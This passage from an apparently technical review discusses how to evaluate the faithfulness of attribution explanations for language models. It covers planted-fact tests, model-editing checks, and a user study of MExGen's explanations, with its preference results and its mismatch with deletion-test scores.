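When testers plant facts in a prompt, they know in advance which parts should score high. The tests of CAGE use arithmetic questions, those of FlashTrace use chains of assignments, and those of ContextCite use hidden instructions. An invented value like X1 = 7 also keeps the model from recalling the value from its training. But the tester still has to assume that the model used the facts as intended. If the model guessed or found a shortcut, a faithful explanation would not match the parts marked as correct. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh reject datasets with such markings for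 this reason, since human intuition should not decide what a model relied on.

Altering the model instead of the input can reduce the doubt. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses pairs of models with different edited facts. In one model Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions the law should therefore count as faithful only for the second model, and a faithfulness measure that rates it equally for both is not working. The explanations in the paper are sentences, but the same approach would work for attribution scores. A tester could edit a model so that its answer depends on a particular word, then check whether deletion tests score the explanation that names that word higher. The tester would also need to check the edit, since an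 edited model can arrive at the same answer in an unintended way.

### What do people make of the explanations?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked people to judge the explanations from their framework, MExGen. They recruited 96 employees of a large technology company who described themselves as machine-learning practitioners working with language models, and kept the data from 88. Each participant saw news articles from a set of ten, with summaries by DistilBART and coloured highlights on the parts of the article with high scores. In seven pairwise comparisons, participants chose between explanations that differed in the scalarizer, the attribution algorithm or the size of the highlighted units.

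For the scalarizers, they could also answer that the two explanations were identical:

| Question | Algorithm | BERTScore | Log-probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better explains how the model wrote the summary? | C-LIME | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| Which better explains how the model wrote the summary? | L-SHAP | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Which do you prefer? | C-LIME | 62.5% | 29.5% | 8.0% |
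| Which do you prefer? | L-SHAP | 64.8% | 31.8% | 3.4% |

BERTScore's lead was statistically significant for both questions. Among the algorithms, participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP on both questions, but neither differed significantly from PartitionSHAP. A small majority (56.2%) preferred highlights that mixed sentences and phrases to highlights of whole sentences, but this difference could be due to chance.

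Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that these results agree overall with their automated tests, but the comparison of algorithms doesn't fit that description well. In the deletion test on the same model and the same collection of articles, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied at 14.7, and PartitionSHAP was well behind at 10.7. Participants saw a difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP, but no clear difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP.

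The researchers acknowledge that the study measures how faithful an explanation seems to participants. The participants couldn't remove a highlighted phrase and see what the model wrote without it. They may have preferred explanations that highlight the parts they would have used themselves, which could favor BERTScore because it compares the content of summaries. The version published in 2025 adds a comparison with explanations that language models write about their own answers, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful.

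*CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) presents a tool that lets people decide which stretches of text receive a score. Participants found explanations made with it more useful than those from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. These ratings are again opinions, but the tool also draws deletion and insertion curves, so users can check whether an explanation they like predicts what the model does.
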